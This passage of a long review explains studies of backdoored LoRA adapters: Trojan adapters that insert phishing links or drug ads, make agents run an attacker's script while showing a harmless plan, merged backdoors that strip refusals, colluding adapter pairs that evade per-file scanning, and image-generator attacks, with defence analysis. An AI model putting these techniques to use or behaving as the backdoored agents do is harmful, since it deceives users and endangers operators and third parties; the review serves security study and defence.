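Each Δ stands for all the changes that one adapter makes. For a single weight matrix, the combined model uses

W_new = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

with one pair of thin matrices from each adapter. In the sum, the backdoor and the advertised skill no longer have to share the same few numbers. If the over-poisoned adapter has rank 8 and the honest one has rank 64, as in some of the study's tests, their sum can have a rank of up to 72. The backdoor then has eight numbers of its own at each adapted matrix.

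Dong and colleagues explain FUSION in terms of attention. For each token, the model divides its attention among the tokens it can draw on, in shares that add up to one. In their account, over-poisoning creates a very strong link between the trigger's tokens and the target's tokens, while the brief training leaves other links almost unchanged. The honest adapter strengthens different links, so adding the two adapters together preserves both sets. This should also reduce false triggers, because the honest adapter raises the shares of ordinary tokens and leaves less attention for the links that lead to the target sentence.

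This explanation is still a hypothesis. The study sketches what the attention might look like, but Dong and colleagues did not measure attention in any adapter. They showed that adding the two adapters works, but this could also happen if the backdoor lay outside the attention matrices. Their adapters changed the feed-forward matrices too, and the later experiments on other adapters, described above, traced backdoors mostly to the feed-forward part. One way to test the explanation would be to delete the attention pieces of an over-poisoned adapter and see whether the backdoor still worked.

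### Spreading a phishing link and a drug advertisement

The main tests covered targeted misinformation. For LLaMA, Dong and colleagues trained adapters on 9,846 examples from OASST1, a collection of general questions and answers in several languages, and tried to make the model give a link to an invented phishing site. For ChatGLM2, they used 10,000 Chinese medical questions and answers and tried to make the model advertise an invented drug. They put the trigger into a little over 500 new questions from each source. An attack counted as a success if the answer contained the link or the drug advertisement's key words, even if the rest of the target sentence was different.

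On LLaMA, the crude attack needed around 30% of the data to be poisoned to succeed reliably. At that level it could succeed nearly every time, although all the adapters that the researchers trained themselves had a rank of only 8. The study found that extra poisoned examples did little harm to the quality of the text, but if every example carries the trigger, the false trigger rate can exceed 90%. Liu and colleagues later needed to poison only 1% or 2% of the data for their topic triggers.

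The crude attack also worked better when the trigger and target both came at the start of the text than when they came at the end. A language model writes from left to right, so whether it adds a link at the end depends on everything it has written before it.

LLaMA's 7B version was harder to attack than the two larger ones, which fits Lelle's later result on two sizes of Qwen. Dong and colleagues suspect that the 7B model had learned more thoroughly from its original training, making it harder for an adapter to teach it something new. They did not test this, and size is not the only factor, because ChatGLM2 was the smallest model and the easiest to attack. With 100 poisoned examples (1% of the data), ChatGLM2 recommended the invented drug in more than 92.5% of its answers to questions with the trigger. This figure must come from the crude attack, although the study's introduction presents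 it as a result of its Trojan adapters in general. Dong and colleagues did not try FUSION on ChatGLM2, and POLISHED succeeded less than 20% of the time on that model with the same share of poisoned data.

POLISHED probably did so badly on ChatGLM2 because it varied the wording too much, leaving the adapter no fixed opening to learn. Among the Chinese answers that GPT-3.5 reworked, 97% of the sentences naming the drug were different from one another, compared with 44% of the target sentences in the English data. The English results fit this explanation. When GPT-3.5 wrote entirely new answers, 59% of the target sentences were different, and the attack on LLaMA was less effective than when GPT-3.5 reworked the old ones. Dong and colleagues add that GPT-3.5 may have followed their instructions less well in Chinese. Attackers using POLISHED face a trade-off, because varied wording makes poisoned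 examples look natural but makes the backdoor harder to learn.

On LLaMA, POLISHED beat the crude attack in the study's direct comparison. But that comparison probably overstates the improvement, because it put the crude attack's trigger and target at the end, the weaker of the two positions.

FUSION was most useful when the attacker had few poisoned examples. On the 13B model, with 5% of the data poisoned, it raised the success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%. It was also clearly better on the 7B model when 10% or less of the data was poisoned. With 30% poisoned, the crude attack did nearly as well. On the 33B model, FUSION was clearly better only with 1% poisoned, and at 5% and 10% it did about as well as the other attacks or slightly worse. Dong and colleagues read the answers and found that the model often began the target sentence correctly but got the link wrong. With 5% and 10%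 poisoned, it produced the opening words in 96% and 93% of answers, and the link in about 12 percentage points fewer.

FUSION also made the large model mix languages more often, which a user might well notice. With 1% of the data poisoned, 47% of the model's answers to ordinary questions contained more than one language, and with 5% poisoned, 40% did, compared with 20% for the base model. Dong and colleagues attribute the increase to the longer training that FUSION needs when poisoned examples are scarce. They argue that mixing languages lowers the automatic scores for text similarity without making the answers worse, but the answers do seem worse for a user who reads only one of the languages.

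### Whether the backdoor works on other models

Dong and colleagues also loaded their Trojan adapters onto Guanaco, Vicuna, Alpaca and LongForm, four fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, each in three sizes. They had trained all the adapters on data with 30% poisoned examples. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the four versions.

| Attack | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
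| Crude, trigger and target at the start | 0–2% | 0–69% | 0–92% |
| Crude, trigger and target at the end | 0–1% | 20–33% | 26–92% |
| POLISHED, existing answers reworked | 38–71% | 49–76% | 70–94% |
| POLISHED, new answers | 3–16% | 23–41% | 19–48% |
| FUSION | 80–100% | 90–100% | 100% |

The crude backdoor almost vanished on the 7B models, although the same share of poisoned data could produce a nearly perfect backdoor on the original LLaMA. On larger models, the result depended heavily on which version received the adapter. With the trigger at the start, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on the 33B LongForm model and never on Guanaco. Fine-tuning by an honest third party can therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, but not reliably.

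POLISHED held up much better than the crude attack when it used reworked answers. This somewhat supports the idea that adapters learn a more general association from more natural examples, though Dong and colleagues did not examine what the adapters had learned.

FUSION beat the crude attack in all twelve cases, by at least 8.3 percentage points. However, the comparison favours FUSION, because its over-poisoned adapter is designed to be added to someone else's weights, as it was here, while the other adapters weren't trained for this. The experiment didn't test a FUSION adapter that had already been combined with an honest adapter, which might be weaker after a user adds another one.

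### How well the backdoor hides

Dong and colleagues checked for false triggers by asking the test questions without the trigger. The link or the drug appeared in fewer than 1% of answers in every setting. The highest rate was 0.97%, or five of 518 answers, from a POLISHED adapter on the 33B model.

A separate test shows why this low rate should be interpreted carefully. Real users won't type the attacker's exact sentence, so Dong and colleagues had ChatGPT reword "Please tell me more about that" in 20 ways and tested the new versions on one FUSION adapter for Vicuna 7B. The original sentence worked about 90% of the time. The ten new versions that also began with "Please" averaged 81%, and the other ten, mostly questions, averaged 46%. Within that second group, "I'd like to know more about that" worked 82% of the time, but "Can you give me a bit more insight?" worked only 6% of the time.

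This helps the attacker, who can reach victims without knowing how they will phrase a request. But it also means that the backdoor responds to everyday polite requests. Ordinary test questions presumably contain few of these, whereas people in long conversations with a chatbot make them often. The resulting phishing links, whether counted as successes or as false triggers, would therefore reach users far more often than the 1% figure suggests.

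Dong and colleagues used the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 general questions, to test whether the adapters damaged ordinary answers. GPT-4 rated each answer as better than, comparable to or worse than one from GPT-3.5. On the 33B LLaMA model, the results for the crude attack and POLISHED stayed close to those of a clean adapter. The clean adapter's answers were rated worse than GPT-3.5's on 45 questions, and the poisoned adapters' answers on 33 to 45. The FUSION results appear to differ more from the clean adapter's.

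| Honest component | Poisoned share | Better than GPT-3.5 | Comparable | Worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | None | 30 | 15 | 35 | 80 |
| Guanaco | 1% | 33 | 17 | 30 | 80 |
| Guanaco | 5% | 29 | 21 | 30 | 80 |
| Guanaco | 10% | 23 | 35 | 3 | 61 |
| Guanaco | 30% | 30 | 28 | 3 | 61 |
| Vicuna | None | 44 | 17 | 19 | 80 |
| Vicuna | 1% | 56 | 10 | 14 | 80 |
| Vicuna | 5% | 13 | 54 | 4 | 71 |
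| Vicuna | 10% | 17 | 52 | 1 | 70 |
| Vicuna | 30% | 42 | 14 | 24 | 80 |

The rows with all 80 judgements suggest that a Trojan adapter can answer ordinary questions about as well as a clean one. In the other four rows, the poisoned models appear much better than the clean ones, losing on only one to four questions, but each row is missing 9 to 19 judgements, and Dong and colleagues don't explain why. If most of the missing judgements were losses, much of the improvement would disappear. In two of these rows, outright wins also fell from 44 to 13 and 17.

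Scores on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge were also close to those of clean models, with the largest drop, at most four percentage points, on the 13B models. Tests of truthfulness, which covered problems such as inventing facts and agreeing with the user's mistakes, found little harm and some improvement. FUSION with 5% of the data poisoned did better than the clean model in all four areas tested, so an attacker could advertise the adapter as unusually truthful.

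Dong and colleagues also recruited 30 volunteers, all graduate students in computer science who knew about language models and poisoning attacks. The volunteers read pairs of answers to ten benchmark questions, one from a clean model and one from a poisoned model. They chose the better answer and said which model they thought was poisoned. They did this for one POLISHED and one FUSION adapter, both made with 30% of the data poisoned, the highest share tested with FUSION.

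The two adapters scored 0.586 and 0.583 for quality, where 0.5 means equal quality and higher scores favour the poisoned model. The scores for spotting the poisoned model were 0.407 and 0.426, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, so these informed readers did slightly worse than guessing. They may have assumed that the better answer came from the clean model, though Dong and colleagues report that the readers relied mainly on the length and formatting of the answers, neither of which was a reliable guide.

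The volunteers judged only answers to questions without the trigger. Dong and colleagues had planned to include the malicious answers, but the invented web address made them easy to spot. With the address removed, the volunteers found these answers as fluent as the clean ones. A real attacker would use a more plausible address, so the malicious answers were easy to spot partly because of the experiment's ethical precautions. Still, the study measured how well the backdoor hides while it is inactive and did not establish how many people it would deceive when triggered.

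The researchers tried three defences of their own, but none was fully effective. They examined the adapter's weights, scanned it with likely prompts and retrained it on clean data.

### Adapters that misuse tools

The two remaining experiments involved agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Dong and colleagues connected the 33B LLaMA model to a computer's command line and to a Gmail account through LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. Smaller LLaMA models often couldn't use the tools properly even without an attack.

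In the command-line experiment, the trigger was a request to download and install VS Code, a widely used code editor. The Trojan adapters were meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script instead. Dong and colleagues used a harmless script that prints "hello world" in place of malware, and they reported their findings to Hugging Face. They trained the adapters on one fixed version of the request and tested them on 100 rewordings by GPT-3.5. They counted downloads and runs separately because an agent can download a script but fail to run it.

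| Attack | Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Issued the attacker's download command | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 10 | 77% | 52% |
| Crude | 30 | 70% | 64% |
| Crude | 50 | 34% | 30% |
| FUSION | 30 | 50% | 28% |
| FUSION | 50 | 55% | 23% |
| FUSION | 100 | 99% | 86% |

The study's headline figure of 86% is the best of three FUSION results, and the other two were below 30%. At both poisoning levels where the two attacks can be compared directly, the crude attack ran the script more often, although FUSION needed much less training. Each setting has only one result, so FUSION's sharp improvement between 50 and 100 poisoned examples might not appear in another attempt. The crude attack ran the script in more than half of the trials at two of its three settings, which is often enough to endanger a computer.

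The conference slides by Dong and colleagues show one successful attack. The agent's written plan gave the editor's real download address, so a user who read only the plan would have seen nothing wrong. But the agent's command fetched the stand-in script and saved it under the editor's file name, and the agent then ran the file. In another trial, with a request worded only slightly differently, the agent fetched the genuine editor.

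The attacks were less successful in the email experiment, where the adapter was supposed to make the agent send a message with a phishing link when the user asked it to send one turning down a meeting. The crude attack succeeded 45% of the time with 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and 63% with 30, but it was ineffective with 50. FUSION was ineffective at every level, so the evidence that an adapter can turn an agent into a phishing tool comes entirely from the crude attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that the email tool's longer instructions weakened the link between trigger and target, but they left this for future work.

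Both experiments used a fixed request that people commonly make. Dong and colleagues chose this for simplicity, and it is realistic in one respect, since thousands of people copy the same installation commands from online tutorials. The rewordings show that the attack doesn't depend on exact phrasing. But they were all requests for the same thing, so it is unclear whether the adapter learned to respond to the editor's name, to any request to install software, or to a combination of the two.

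The false-trigger test doesn't settle this either. None of the 100 other commands in the command-line experiment set off the backdoor, but Dong and colleagues chose commands unrelated to the trigger, such as a question about how many user groups the computer has. A request to install a different editor would have been a harder test.

The tests also leave out longer tasks. A programmer might ask an agent to set up a whole project, and the agent might decide twenty steps later that it needs an editor. By then its prompt would contain earlier messages, file contents and the results of previous commands. The weak email results are a reason to doubt that these backdoors would still work with so much extra text. The triggers also did not depend on the surrounding conversation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attack easier to detect in use, because one alert user can report the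 strange behaviour and the operator can remove the adapter.

Dong and colleagues' agent was at the lowest level of a five-level scale of agent ability, which they borrow from earlier work. An agent at this level only carries out the step that the user describes. The researchers expect attacks on more capable agents to be stealthier and do more damage. For example, an agent that reads and answers someone's email unprompted could secretly forward medical reports to the attacker. They did not build such an attack.

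## What happens when adapters are merged?

FUSION made a Trojan adapter by adding a second set of weight changes to a clean one. A merged adapter can end up with a backdoor in two ways. An attacker can merge a backdoor into somebody else's clean adapter, test the result, and publish it as a single file. Or a user can download several adapters and merge them for legitimate reasons, not knowing that an attacker made one or two of them. In the second case, the attacker has to guess which other adapters the user will include and how much weight the user will give each one.

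### Why a backdoor can survive, fade or damage the task

Merging multiplies each adapter's weight change, Δ₁ or Δ₂, by a coefficient, c₁ or c₂, and adds the results to the base model's weights, W. When the numbers h arrive at a layer, the output is

Wh + c₁Δ₁h + c₂Δ₂h

Suppose the first adapter has a backdoor and the second is benign. When the prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor still works if Δ₂h doesn't cancel Δ₁h's push towards the attacker's answer. Δ₂h often doesn't cancel it, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If Δ₁h is also large without the trigger, as with an over-poisoned adapter, the backdoor disrupts ordinary answers and weakens the advertised skill.

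A backdoor can fade in a merge if its adapter gets a small coefficient. Averaging six adapters, for example, gives each a coefficient of one sixth. The backdoor may then stop working entirely, rather than work a sixth as often, because a model picks its next token by comparing scores. Suppose the ordinary token leads the attacker's token by 4 points, and the backdoor adds 6 points to the attacker's token. At full strength, the attacker's token wins by 2 points. At half strength, the backdoor adds only 3 points, so the ordinary token wins by 1.

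Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, saw a backdoor disappear in this way. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Llama-3-8B, each for a different classification task, and put an ordinary backdoor, triggered by a rare word, into one of them. The backdoor worked every time in that copy but never after the three were merged, whichever of four merging methods they used.

Image generators showed a milder version of the same effect. *When LoRA Betrays* reports that a backdoor tied to an object succeeded 99.8% of the time alone and 91.6% in a stack of four adapters. A backdoor tied to a style fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. The images also matched ordinary prompts less well as the stack grew, so the adapters were interfering with one another's intended functions too.

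The merging software also makes a difference. Some tools add the thin matrices first and multiply them afterwards:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms are not part of either adapter and can interfere with both. Concatenating the thin matrices, so that each B is multiplied only by its own A, gives the exact sum of the two adapters' updates.

All this describes one layer. Each layer's output goes through further nonlinear steps before it affects the answer, so two adapters can together have an effect that neither has alone.

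### One backdoor for many adapters

In the final version of *LoRATK*, published in 2025, Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor adapter once and merged it into adapters for many different tasks, with no further training. An attacker could therefore copy popular adapters from a public library and add the same backdoor to each, whereas having to retrain for every task would limit the attack to a few adapters.

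The benign adapters covered eight tests of everyday reasoning, a set of medical exam questions and a set of short programming problems. The main base models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The three hidden behaviours were dropping the model's safeguards, answering with hostility and refusing to help. The three triggers were a nonsense word, a phrase about OpenAI and a statement of the current year. In the results below, each Llama prompt contained one trigger and each Mistral prompt contained all three.

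The table compares LoRATK's simplest recommended method, which puts the backdoor only in the feed-forward part of the model, with a FUSION-style merge, which spreads it over every kind of matrix. All figures are percentages, averaged over the hidden behaviours and benign adapters with different sets of matrices.

| Model and task | Honest adapter, task score | LoRATK, task score | LoRATK, attack success | FUSION-style, task score | FUSION-style, attack success |
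|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8 | 80.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama, medicine | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0 | 60.9 | 98.9 |
| Llama, programming | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6 | 27.4 | 99.6 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 86.2 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 68.3 |
| Mistral, medicine | 60.0 | 53.3 | 98.7 | 57.8 | 98.5 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3 | 19.7 | 98.5 | 30.1 | 99.6 |

The backdoor nearly always survived. The advertised skill survived less well, especially in programming, where the merged adapter's score fell by a fifth on Llama and by more than two fifths on Mistral. Somebody who had used the original adapter would probably notice the drop. FUSION-style merging preserved the skill better in all three Mistral tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to the model family. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

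An attacker who has the task data can get better results than merging by training one adapter on reasoning examples and poisoned examples together. On Llama, this gave a task score of 87.4% and an attack success rate of 99.7%, but it requires suitable data for every task. Training a finished adapter further on poisoned examples avoids that requirement and made the backdoor almost perfect, but it cut the reasoning score on Llama to 41.3%. Merging sacrifices some reliability and quality but saves the attacker nearly all the work.

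The wording of the poisoned answers also affected whether the hostile behaviour survived merging. In Liu and colleagues' original benchmark data, every hostile answer was the same short insult. An adapter learned this almost perfectly but lost it in merging. When they merged adapters with the same kinds of matrices, the hostile behaviour appeared in only 0.6% of triggered answers. After another model rewrote the insult in many different ways, it appeared in 27.6%, and with a FUSION-style merge, the rate rose from 23.3% to 87.0%. Dong and colleagues had found that too much variety made a backdoor harder to learn in Chinese. Both results can be right, since a fixed sentence may be easy to learn but also easy to disrupt.

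### Why the feed-forward part matters

Liu and colleagues chose the feed-forward part because their backdoors were mostly stored there. In one Llama adapter that covered every kind of matrix, deleting the feed-forward pieces cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, a clearer result than in their earlier experiments on Llama 2.

Putting the backdoor only in the feed-forward matrices also keeps it from overlapping with the changes made by many benign adapters, which alter only attention matrices, commonly Q and V. For every matrix in the model, either Δ₁ or Δ₂ is then zero. When Liu and colleagues merged a Q-and-V backdoor into Q-and-V reasoning adapters, it worked 41.8% of the time. A feed-forward backdoor merged into the same adapters worked 96.2% of the time.

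Avoiding collisions can't be the whole explanation, because the feed-forward backdoor also worked 95.0% of the time when merged with benign adapters that changed every kind of matrix, including feed-forward ones. A backdoor spread over all the matrices worked only 61.5% of the time. Concentrating the backdoor therefore seems to help even when the benign adapter changes the same matrices. This matters because adapters that change every kind of matrix are now the most common type for recent Llama models. They made up 558 of the 796 LoRAs that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2025.

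The same experiments also show that an adapter can carry a backdoor in its attention matrices alone, although the feed-forward matrices are a convenient place for one. Adapters that changed only Q and V, trained on a mixture of task data and poisoned data, had an attack success rate of 100%. A backdoor in all four kinds of attention matrix survived merging 96.5% of the time.

Adding feed-forward pieces to a Q-and-V adapter produces a combination that hardly any benign adapter has, so a platform could flag such files with few false alarms. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that also fills in the missing attention pieces, which gives the file the same layout as thousands of others. On Llama, this version did about as well as the simple one.

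The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a separate test of LoRATK on two smaller models. Merging in the backdoor cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests from 98–99% to 9–10%, while accuracy on a reading test fell by only about one point. The attack scored 95–96% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but that model had refused at most 2% of the requests before the merge, so the score is meaningless. The Qwen result is good evidence that the damage survives merging, but weaker evidence that the backdoor stays hidden, because the survey doesn't report how often the merged model refuses harmful requests without the trigger. The test also used the same reasoning dataset for the benign adapter and the first stage of the backdoor adapter, so it provides little evidence about reusing one backdoor across unrelated tasks.

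### Poisoning an adapter whose training data is missing

LoRATK uses the same backdoor for every adapter, but an attacker can also tailor one to a particular adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack, CBA, that does this using only the adapter's published weights and description. To replace the missing training data, the attacker has a stronger language model write suitable questions and collects the adapter's own answers. The attacker then trains a heavily poisoned adapter on top of the original and merges the two, giving the original more weight wherever the advertised task depends on it most.

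Chen and colleagues tried CBA on six public adapters: a safety classifier, a chatbot, a tool that masks personal data, a medical adviser, a generator of satirical Russian news and a tool that translates plain language into database queries. The table gives attack success rates and false trigger rates for the first four, which they also attacked with other methods.

| Adapter and hidden behaviour | FUSION-style merge: success / false triggers | Further training on poisoned data: success / false triggers | CBA: success / false triggers |
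|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier: passes malicious content as safe | 55% / 20% | 82% / 15% | 82% / 7% |
| Chatbot: disparages Joe Biden | 64% / 39% | 86% / 78% | 78% / 35% |
| Data masker: leaves personal data visible | 31% / 3% | 84% / 61% | 77% / 18% |
| Medical adviser: recommends a brand when a basketball player comes up | 21% / 9% | 64% / 60% | 67% / 34% |

On the remaining two adapters, CBA succeeded about 94% of the time, with false trigger rates of 14% for the Russian news generator and 26% for the database translator. All six adapters performed about as well as before on their advertised tasks, and some improved slightly.

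Chen and colleagues summarize the gain as 50% to 70% fewer false triggers than the baselines. This is roughly right compared with the worst alternative for each of the four adapters in the table. It does not hold against FUSION, which set off far fewer false triggers in the data masker and the medical adviser. But FUSION also failed on most of the triggered inputs for those two adapters, so it would be of little use to an attacker.

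A one-third false trigger rate is still very high. If it held in everyday use, the medical adviser would recommend the attacker's brand to a third of patients who hadn't mentioned basketball, and people would soon notice. The safety classifier is more worrying. The clean version passed 4.7% of malicious content as safe, and CBA raised this to only 6.8%, an increase few users would detect.

The experiments also show that the coefficients directly control a backdoor's strength. Using plain averaging, Chen and colleagues increased the poisoned adapter's share in the safety classifier across three settings, and the attack success rate rose from 16% to 39% to 83%. At the highest share, plain averaging closely matched CBA's success rate on all four adapters, with false trigger rates of 9%, 42%, 32% and 40%. CBA's weighting reduced those rates to 7%, 35%, 18% and 34%, a fairly modest improvement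 except on the data masker. The ability to adjust the backdoor's strength without retraining may be more useful to an attacker than this improvement.

### When the user does the merging

If other people will do the merging, the attacker needs a backdoor that survives dilution. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by merging one malicious image classifier with five benign ones. An existing attack succeeded 98.6% of the time when the attacker had retrained all the malicious model's weights, but only 57.3% of the time when the attacker had used a rank-8 LoRA, which changes the weights much less. LoBAM's own attack makes up for this by amplifying the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one before the attacker uploads the malicious model. It succeeded around 98% of the time in most tests. Amplifying the whole malicious model, including its useful parts, didn't work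 at all.

Amplification transferred badly to language models. When Yuan and colleagues tried LoBAM on Llama-3-8B with the weaker of two amplifications, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time after merging. The stronger one raised this to 100% but, with the simplest merging method, cut the merged model's accuracy at recognizing hate speech from 85.8% to 60.8%. Before merging, the malicious model also scored zero on its advertised task, so anyone who tried it first would have rejected it. Dilution alone, however, does not protect against an attacker who plans for it. Yuan and colleagues' own attack, which amplifies the backdoor and then trains the model on its advertised task, succeeded at least 91.8% of the time with all four merging methods, and accuracy stayed within 3.4 points of a clean merge.

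In these attacks, one component contains the whole backdoor, so a good enough test of that component could find it. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, split the harm between two adapters so that testing either one alone could not reveal it. One adapter made the model write in the style of Shakespeare and the other was for mathematics. The model still refused harmful requests with either adapter alone, but complied when both were merged in. The requests needed no trigger because the combination of adapters acts as one.

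The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer, according to the stricter of Ding's two automatic judges. AdvBench and HarmBench are standard collections of such requests.

| Model and test | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.1% |
| Llama3-8B, AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.9% |
| Gemma2-2B, AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.4% |
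| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama3-8B, HarmBench | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemma2-2B, HarmBench | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |

The other judge put Qwen's AdvBench result at 100%. The HarmBench figures are probably the better guide, because Ding made the adapters using other requests from AdvBench. Even on HarmBench, the merged models gave harmful answers to about half to two thirds of the requests.

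Merging adapters can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so Ding needed to show that this particular pair was responsible. On Llama, Ding merged each of the two with a benign coding adapter. The coding adapter alone had a harmful-answer rate of 16.0%, nearly triple the base model's 5.6%, which shows that fine-tuning can erode safeguards with no attacker involved. Adding the style adapter left the rate at 16.4%, and adding the mathematics adapter reduced it to 4.3%. The colluding pair did not damage the models generally. Their scores on a broad knowledge test moved by less than a point, and they rarely refused harmless requests.

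Merging allows this because refusing is close to an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal is above 5, and a harmful request produces a signal of 10. If each adapter lowers the signal by 3, the model still refuses with one adapter, at 7, but complies with both, at 4. The real mechanism is surely less tidy, but Ding's measurements fit this picture. Either adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more likely but left refusals as strong as before, and refusals broke down only when both were present.

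Ding also split the harmful behaviour across three and four adapters. On Llama, the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 60.5% with two adapters to about 65%, and each adapter looked a little safer on its own. But a victim has to install the full set, so Ding considers two or three the most practical number for an attacker.

Ding's controls don't show whether a colluding pair would still work when other adapters are loaded too. *LoRango* (2026) tested this in image generators, using pairs of adapters that together replace what the user asked for, such as the subject or the style. One adapter adds a faint pattern to the model's internal numbers, and the other has an effect only when that pattern is present. Matched pairs succeeded 98–99% of the time, compared with 3–5% for single adapters and 0.5% for mismatched pairs. With four unrelated adapters also loaded, matched pairs succeeded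 87–99% of the time. Users of image generators routinely combine adapters, but it is not known whether language models would behave the same way.

### How many combinations there are to check

A platform that scans each upload separately is unlikely to catch a colluding pair. Each adapter refuses harmful requests on its own. Ding ran PEFTGuard, the weight-based detector by Sun and colleagues, on the Llama pair, and it classed both adapters as benign. To catch such a pair, the platform would have to test the adapters together.

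For N adapters, the number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2. A library of 10,000 adapters needs 10,000 single checks but

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pair checks. If one check takes a minute, a single machine finishes the adapters in a week and the pairs in 95 years. Sets of three number about 167 billion and would take more than 300,000 years. The work also never ends, because the next upload has to be tested with each of the 10,000 adapters already there.

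Exhaustive scanning is intractable, as Ding says, if it has to cover sets of every size, but checking only pairs is feasible. A thousand machines could check the 50 million pairs in about five weeks. Fewer pairs need checking in practice, since people normally merge adapters made for the same base model. Liu and colleagues counted 848 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which make 359,128 pairs, and one machine could check these in about eight months. However, a check using one set of merging coefficients may not cover the others that users can choose, and an attacker who knows that a platform checks pairs can switch to sets of three.

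The number of possible pairs is also a problem for the attacker. A user who picked two adapters at random from 10,000 would have one chance in 49,995,000 of choosing the colluding pair. The attacker therefore has to get users to install both, for instance by presenting them as a matching set or recommending one in the other's description. This gives platforms a much shorter list of pairs to check first: those from the same account, those whose descriptions mention each other, and those that people often download together. An attacker with two accounts can avoid the first check, but it is hard to avoid all three and still find victims.

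A user doesn't need to check 50 million pairs, only the one combination in use. Checking that combination is a good defence against Ding's attack, because the merged model needs no trigger and plain harmful requests expose it. Even Gemma, which had the lowest rate in the table, gave harmful answers to 47.8% of HarmBench requests. If the requests are roughly independent, the chance that it would refuse ten in a row is about one in 700. The user has to run this test after merging, at the strengths they will use, and compare the result with the base model. Testing the two advertised skills would not reveal the attack, since both still work.

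Checking the combination in use spares the user from choosing which adapters to test together, but it is a much weaker defence if the combination also needs a trigger. A user who merges in one of Yuan and colleagues' models has only one combination to test, but an unlimited number of prompts that might contain the trigger. The same is true of an adapter that an attacker has already merged and republished, which reaches the user as a single file. Ding's review of earlier attacks includes some in which the components are harmless separately and the merged model misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

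It also assumes that the combination stays the same. Someone who switches ten adapters on and off as needed has 1,023 possible combinations, even without changing the adapters' strengths. A company that attaches adapters on request could have far more, although it could limit the work by testing each combination when a customer first asks for it and saving the result.

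## What other harm can a compromised adapter do?

A compromised adapter often hurts someone other than the person who installed it. For anyone deciding whether to install one, it is therefore more useful to group backdoors by who they hurt than by what the model does when the trigger appears, which is how researchers usually group them. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives bypassed refusals, negative tone and favouritism as examples of what a model might do. Slanted or false content hurts the user who believes it. A model that drops its safeguards mainly hurts the operator, the person or company that runs it for others. The code a model writes, or the commands it issues, can hurt people who have never used it. A single harm, such as a stolen password, can affect all three groups.

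### Slanted answers and altered pictures

In most of the experiments described so far, the user is the victim. The phishing links, the invented drug and the stray mentions of Amazon appear in otherwise sensible answers, so the user has little reason to doubt them.

Image generators are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and people make many adapters for them. People trained 868,069 LoRAs a month on Civitai, a popular sharing site, according to a case study by the cloud company Runpod cited in *Customization under Fire*.

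*When LoRA Betrays*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes an attack called MasqLoRA. In the main test, the adapter is advertised as drawing a car. If the prompt asks for "a cool car", it draws a cat, a dog or a plane instead, depending on the version. The researchers tested the attack on two widely used image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. For each version of the adapter, they generated 5,000 pictures with the trigger and 5,000 without it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the attack had worked. The match score in the table measures how well pictures fit ordinary prompts, with higher scores being better.

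| Adapter | Attack success, SD 1.5 | Attack success, SDXL | Match score, SD 1.5 | Match score, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| Ordinary poisoning | 5.4% | 4.9% | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 99.6% | 31.4 | 32.0 |

MasqLoRA's pictures fit ordinary prompts slightly less well than the clean adapter's. But the clean adapter also scored a little below Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no adapter (33.1), so a user would have trouble telling the damage from the drop that customization normally causes.

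Much carries over from language models, because the LoRA works in the same way and its numbers are just as unreadable. But ordinary poisoning barely works here. The attack succeeded about one time in 20, even though poisoned pictures made up 30% of the training data. Lelle's small language model learned a perfect backdoor with only a little over 4% of its training data poisoned.

MasqLoRA gets around this by using the way an image generator divides its work. One part, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. Another part starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, guided by those numbers. MasqLoRA's training pushes the text encoder to represent the trigger phrase as the base model represents the attacker's target:

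E_adapted("cool car") ≈ E_base("cat")

The base model can already draw cats, so the adapter mostly has to learn to treat the trigger as another word for "cat". The language models discussed here have no separate part for reading the prompt, so this shortcut has no exact equivalent in them. The contrast may also be smaller than it appears from the figures. A common adjective attached to the object the adapter is advertised as drawing is a hard trigger to learn, and ordinary poisoning might do better with a nonsense word.

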